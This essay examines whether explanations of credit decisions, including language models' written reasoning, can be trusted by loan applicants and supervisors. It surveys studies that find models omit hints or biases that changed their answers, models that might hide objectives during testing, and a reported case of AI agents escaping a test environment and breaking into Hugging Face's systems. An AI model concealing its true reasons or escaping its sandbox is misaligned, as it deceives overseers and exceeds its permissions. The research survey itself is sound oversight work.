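The letter explaining a refused loan comes from the bank, whose decision the applicant may want to challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this makes post hoc explanations unsuitable for such letters. They call debugging a model a cooperative context, because everyone involved wants the explanation to be right. A loan refusal is an adversarial context, because the bank benefits from giving an explanation that the applicant can't contest.

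The bank can produce such a letter without lying. According to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only many facts about how its output depends on its inputs. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model, and each choice can change the stated reason. Repeated dealings might keep the bank honest, since people stop trusting an expert whose explanations turn out to be wrong, but most applicants receive one letter and never test the reason in it.

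Experiments by Bordt and colleagues suggest how much choice the bank has. On a German credit dataset with 20 items per person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. In one test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a set of boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression of about the same accuracy. On medical data, the SHAP explanations of a model that was 96 per cent accurate were hard to tell from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels.

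Suppose the bank's model would have approved the applicant if their debts had been 9,000, if their income had been higher, or if they had lived in another district. A letter that mentions only the debts would be true, but it would give the applicant no reason to ask whether their address affected the decision.

### What an explanation can still do for the applicant

The argument is a good reason not to treat the letter as evidence that the bank behaved properly. But Bordt and colleagues also call such explanations "either trivial or harmful", which is too strong for a true counterfactual. If the letter gives debts of 14,000 as the reason and the applicant had already repaid 6,000 of that, the applicant can contest the decision at once. An applicant who cuts their debts to 9,000 and is refused again can ask the bank why its statement no longer holds.

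The law can also narrow the bank's choice of explanation. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment came three years after Bordt and colleagues wrote. Under that judgment, a letter that never mentioned the district would probably be unlawful if the model had used the district. American lenders also may not omit a principal reason. But the bank would still pick the method that estimates which reasons are principal, so somebody independent has to be able to check the result.

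In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Łukasz Górski wants applicants to receive a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate. A bank that used an applicant's district would therefore have to explain why it was entitled to, and it couldn't do that with a SHAP value. The justification is useful as long as it doesn't replace the technical explanation. High debts can justify almost any refusal, so a bank that had to provide only a justification could give the same one to everyone it refused.

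In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to match methods to legal duties systematically. A legal expert on the team worked out what each duty requires, for whom and when. The team then scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combined the scores for each article of the Act. SHAP got 5 for including relevant features and 5 for leaving out irrelevant ones, while LIME got 2 for each. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, got 5 for leaving out irrelevant features but 1 for stability.

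Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores rest on expert judgement and do not prove compliance. The scores also describe how each method performs when its user wants a good explanation. SHAP's top marks apply only when it is calculated exactly. None of the seven properties measures how freely a bank can choose the reference applicants, although that choice can decide whether income or debts come out as the main reason. The ranking is therefore more useful to a bank that wants to comply than to an applicant who doubts the bank's compliance.

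### Can a language model give its own reasons?

If the bank uses a language model, another solution seems simpler. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the bank could send the applicant that text or a summary of it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether such reasoning mentions what changed the answer. Its researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint had influenced the model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Training the models on whether their final answers were correct raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the study's result as less than 20 per cent, which is consistent with the averages of 25 and 39 per cent only if it refers to particular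 settings.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times.

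The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases on average, with rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. They acknowledged using a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but acknowledged following an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 35.5 per cent of the time. Acknowledgement rates did not clearly rise with model size.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated model. The rates evidently depend heavily on the test, so a regulator could not use either as a general measure of the model's honesty.

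Young also ran a keyword search, which found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases and the final answer in about 28.6 per cent. The prompts asked for exactly one answer choice, so the models had little reason to discuss the hint in the final answer, though Young interprets the gap as suppression. The gap still matters to an applicant, because a bank is more likely to pass on the final answer than pages of reasoning.

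Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested loan decisions. They took 2,500 synthetic applications and made pairs that differed in one attribute. They then looked for attributes that shifted a model's decisions but were cited in at most 30 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

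All seven models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested had at least one such bias. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one version of the applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. Two Google models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Rewriting one attribute can accidentally change another, so the researchers are more sure that some effects exist than which direction they run in.

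Reasoning that omits the deciding factor does not describe the procedure actually applied, even if it sounds sensible, but it can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves help an observer predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models do, even stronger ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own internal computations did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. These results suggest that models have some special access to their own workings. However, Barez and colleagues cite a contrary result, that models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models.

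Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes that nobody had planted. For example, a model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

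As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the result, and a full investigation costs about $1 to $2. The bank could test a draft refusal letter the same way. If the letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason, the bank can lower the debts and rerun the model several times, then restore them, change the district and rerun it again. The bank can use a language model's own account for ideas about what to test, but it shouldn't send that account untested.

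### Guidance for operators

A loan officer mainly needs to know when to distrust the model, and error rates show this more directly than explanations do. Explanations may also help if they let the officer verify something, as the user studies found, but an accurate view of a model's internals doesn't guarantee that they will. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that mechanistic methods failed to correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect. It recommends that regulators ask for empirical evidence that a tool helps people detect and correct errors, which is a sensible standard for attribution tools too.

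*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that compliance for AI agents that act over many steps will depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on the agent's written reasoning. If an agent orders the wrong spare parts, a record of these can show which figure the agent misread and who approved the order. The record may not show why the agent misread it, but an operator can often fix the problem without knowing why.

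### Testing the model instead of reading its explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that a supervisor must be able to submit applications and see the decisions to check whether a bank's explanations match its model. With that access, the supervisor can ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly, on data it chooses.

Newer evidence suggests that the value of access to a model's internals depends on what the auditor is checking. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their resources. When the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than access to the model's internals did. Access to internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported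 the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input.

Both tasks used small classifiers, so the effects may not be the same size at a bank. The pattern still makes sense, because a supervisor needs many answers if it trusts them, but needs to see where they come from if it suspects cheating.

Supervisors should also test the reasons a model gives, because counting only approvals can miss disparities in those reasons. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) had language models decide on real American mortgage applications. One model, Mistral, showed almost no disparity in its decisions, yet gave applicants from minority neighbourhoods different reasons for refusal, and more of them. Instructing models to avoid bias sometimes made disparities worse, and made the models more likely to give these applicants the reason "Other", which is nearly impossible to contest.

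It is harder to say whether fair outputs are enough. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft, uses 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications written to differ only in whether the name suggests a Black or a White applicant. The main model tested showed no bias in its decisions, but its internal activations differed between the groups. When the researchers added a magnified version of that difference to the activations at certain layers, almost all the decisions reversed.

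The smallest push they tried was five times the average difference between the groups, so this shows what the information could do, but not that it affected any applicant. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that another language model could rewrite the prompt in ways that brought out a bias against Black applicants. A bank that changes its prompt should therefore run its fairness tests again. They could not trace the difference to specific features with sparse autoencoders, so a supervisor who saw their results would know that there was a difference but not what to have the bank remove.

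### Could mechanistic findings serve as evidence?

Behavioural tests can't verify some claims about a model, even in principle. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept these tests as sufficient evidence about bias, robustness and whether a model has a given capability. They reject them as evidence that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hid one during testing would produce the same record as a model without one. They therefore want evaluators to also collect mechanistic evidence, such as the results of probes and activation patching.

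The first obstacle is access to the internals of leading models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as highly limited for outsiders and dependent on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything not already public.

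A bank that rents a language model is only slightly better off. It typically has the prompts and logs but not the weights, which *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls grey-box access. According to the same paper, an outside regulator would probably start with only inputs and outputs. Developers reasonably worry that evaluators with full access to activations might reconstruct parts of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests reducing this risk by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Both arrangements seem workable for a financial supervisor too.

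The second obstacle is that two competent analysts may report different things. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether circuits could supply the description of a system's general logic that the AI Act requires. The test used GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Finding a circuit involves many choices, including how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of options from published work and got a usable circuit from 7,561 of them. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about how many components it used and whether they were mostly in the early, middle or late layers.

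Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the combinations, was that the behaviour lies in many components concentrated in the early layers. The next, from 28.5 per cent, was that it lies in a few components in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but 27.1 per cent of pairs of equal-sized circuits still led to different statements about the layers.

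Mahale's result covers only one small, old model and one task, and the circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, so they carry some information. But even if everyone had to make the most influential choice the same way, 59.4 per cent of pairs would still disagree. Bordt and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a company could run several defensible analyses of a neural network's internals and file the one it liked best. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines for reviewing such findings, which would at least make this harder to do unnoticed. It also notes that regulations specify what transparency is required but not the method, so no company has to use circuits.

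Not everyone could use this evidence. A statement that the early layers matter would mean nothing to the applicant, and little to a supervisor without specialist staff. A probe's result is easier to act on. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. A supervisor could use these figures without knowing how the probe works, as long as they came from a fair test.

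A negative result from a probe is much weaker evidence. It shows that the model isn't doing what the probe learned to detect, but a hidden objective might look different. When Goyal and colleagues tested detectors on kinds of lies missing from the training data, more access to the model's internals did not always help. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. Seth and Sankarapu concede that mechanistic interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap on its own.

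Tools that read activations may add little to ordinary observation. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Access to three such tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the agent's predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature and the behaviour but almost never showed that one caused the other. The study excluded activation patching and other methods that change the model, so the result isn't evidence against them.

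For now, mechanistic findings could better support a specific accusation against a model than a general assurance about it. If a supervisor suspects that a model uses district in its decisions, an experiment showing that the decisions change when this information is removed would be strong evidence. Such an experiment could not show that the model contains nothing else to worry about.

### What documentation, simpler models and human review leave unmet

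Testing covers most of what a supervisor needs, but applicants can't learn from it why they were refused. Other alternatives to post hoc explanation have different gaps.

Documentation helps a supervisor find out what the bank decided before the model existed, such as which records it trained on and why it included the district. It also gives the supervisor something to hold the bank to. But Bordt and colleagues warn that choices about data, features and settings leave plenty of room for manipulation even if the bank discloses everything, and that checking them takes considerable staff and money. A supervisor with five employees, for example, may learn little from a million lines of code. Documentation also can't establish what a language model will do in untested situations.

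An inherently interpretable model is the best option for the applicant. With a points score, the letter can state how many points the applicant lost on each factor, and anyone with the score sheet can check it. The officer and the supervisor can use the same sheet. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that tests this when the parties have opposing interests. The bank still has some discretion, because it chooses which factors go into the score and which comparison group determines the main reason. This option doesn't exist for work that only a language model can do.

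Human review is the only one of these alternatives that can directly change the outcome for the applicant. A reviewer can accept proof that the applicant has repaid a loan, or consider a new job that was not in the model's input. To do this, the reviewer needs access to the full file and the authority to override the model's decision. A reviewer who sees only a score of 56 and a limit of 60 will probably confirm the refusal.

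Applicants also have to know what to dispute, so a right to review works much better when they get a short, accurate letter explaining the refusal. The right only helps people who ask for a review. A reviewer who handles one file at a time is unlikely to notice that refusals cluster in a single district, so even a bank with excellent reviewers needs a supervisor who tests the model.
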